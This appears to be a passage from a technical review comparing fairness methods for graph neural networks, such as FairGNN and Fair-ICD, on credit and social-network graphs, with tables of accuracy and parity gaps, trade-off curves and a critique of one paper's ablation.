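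The tests do agree on Bail, where FairGNN's Δ_SP was 7.4 points in Ma and colleagues' tests, 7.3 in Qian and colleagues' and 7.5 in Dong and colleagues', all close to the base-rate gap. On Credit, FairGNN raised the GCN's gap by 7.9 points in Ma and colleagues' tests but lowered it by 7.1 in Qian and colleagues', which used the larger and more segregated version of the graph.

### What a trade-off curve adds

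Each row in a results table describes one setting of a method, but raising the fairness weights usually trades some accuracy for a smaller fairness gap. Dong and colleagues plot this tradeoff for FairGNN on Credit, using the AUC and Δ_EO of the settings in their search. The useful settings are those on the Pareto frontier, for which no other setting is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

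Qian and colleagues' appendix gives four results for FairGNN on Pokec-z, one for each epoch-selection rule:

| Rule | Accuracy (%) | Δ_SP (points) | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 66.8 | 1.15 | No |
| Lowest loss | 68.6 | 1.02 | Yes |
| Highest AUC | 68.7 | 1.34 | Yes |
| Proposed rule | 68.2 | 0.84 | Yes |

The lowest-loss result beats the thresholds result on both accuracy and fairness, so there is no reason to choose the thresholds result. The other three are different compromises between the two measures. If the bank would give up as much as one point of accuracy for the smallest gap, it would choose the last one. A table with only the thresholds result would make FairGNN look worse than it is.

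A curve also lets us compare two methods at equal accuracy. Suppose method A has 70% accuracy and a Δ_SP of 4 points, while method B has 67% accuracy and a Δ_SP of 1 point. Neither method is better on both measures. If B's curve shows that it can also reach 70% accuracy with a Δ_SP of 3 points, B is better at that accuracy.

There is a simple yardstick for any point on such a curve. The bank could take a plain GCN and, for a random share of applicants, ignore its prediction and give them the more common label. If it did this for half of all applicants, Δ_SP would halve, and accuracy would fall halfway to that of a model that gives everyone the same label. Nobody would recommend lending this way, but a fairness method should at least do better. For Qian and colleagues' new graphs, the comparison with FairGNN at the same Δ_SP works out as follows:

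| Graph | Δ_SP of both (points) | Accuracy, FairGNN (%) | Accuracy, GCN with random replacement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syn-1 | 1.8 | 85.1 | 56.7 |
| Syn-2 | 1.2 | 74.7 | 51.8 |
| New German | 18.9 | 77.5 | 79.3 |
| New Bail | 9.3 | 91.6 | 90.0 |
| New Credit | 6.8 | 79.0 | 79.8 |
| Sport | 78.5 | 94.5 | 93.7 |
| Occupation | 22.8 | 80.9 | 80.3 |

On the synthetic graphs, FairGNN beats random replacement by more than 20 points. On New German and New Credit it does no better than random replacement, even though the table of averages shows it cutting New Credit's gap by more than half. This may be because some of its runs gave nearly everyone the positive label, and averaging those with ordinary runs has the same effect as random replacement. Its Δ_SP on New Credit varies widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points, as large as the average. The bank should plot individual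 runs as well as averages.

### Combining an adversary with counterfactuals

On Credit, GEAR reduced δ_CF almost to zero but hardly changed Δ_SP. This suggests combining its counterfactuals with an adversary like FairGNN's, which acts on the classifier itself.

Fair-ICD, the method in *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing*, is a combination of this kind, since it uses both counterfactual neighbours and an adversary. The paper tests it on Pokec-n with three types of GNN and five runs each. FairVGNN, one of the methods it competes with, masks features that reveal s. In each cell, the first number is accuracy in percent and the second is Δ_SP in points:

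| Type of GNN | Plain | FairGNN | NIFTY | FairVGNN | Fair-ICD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 68.6 / 3.8 | 67.4 / 3.3 | 67.2 / 1.2 | 66.1 / 1.7 | 69.1 / 0.7 |
| GIN | 69.3 / 3.7 | 67.1 / 3.8 | 66.4 / 3.8 | 68.4 / 1.9 | 69.7 / 1.4 |
| GraphSAGE | 69.0 / 3.1 | 67.0 / 3.0 | 68.5 / 3.8 | 68.5 / 1.1 | 69.3 / 1.2 |

Fair-ICD was the most accurate method in every row. It also had the smallest gap with a GCN and with GIN, a GNN that sums over neighbours instead of averaging, but FairVGNN's gap was slightly smaller with GraphSAGE. FairGNN hardly improved on the plain models here, and its gap was no smaller with GIN. Since the plain models' gaps were under four points, any method had much less bias to remove than in Dai and Wang's tests.

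These results do not show that the improvement comes from combining the two ideas. The paper motivates its approach by comparing three ways to alter the graph: dropping edges, masking features, and replacing neighbours with counterfactual ones. But their figures are identical to the final results of NIFTY, FairVGNN and Fair-ICD with a GCN, including the standard deviations. The paper is therefore comparing complete methods, and the figure for counterfactual neighbours already includes the effect of the adversary.

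A proper test would require training Fair-ICD without the adversary, then without the counterfactual neighbours, tuning each version separately, and reporting δ_CF. Without such a test, we know only that Fair-ICD can reach parity on one graph, which FairGNN also did in Dai and Wang's tests on the same graph.
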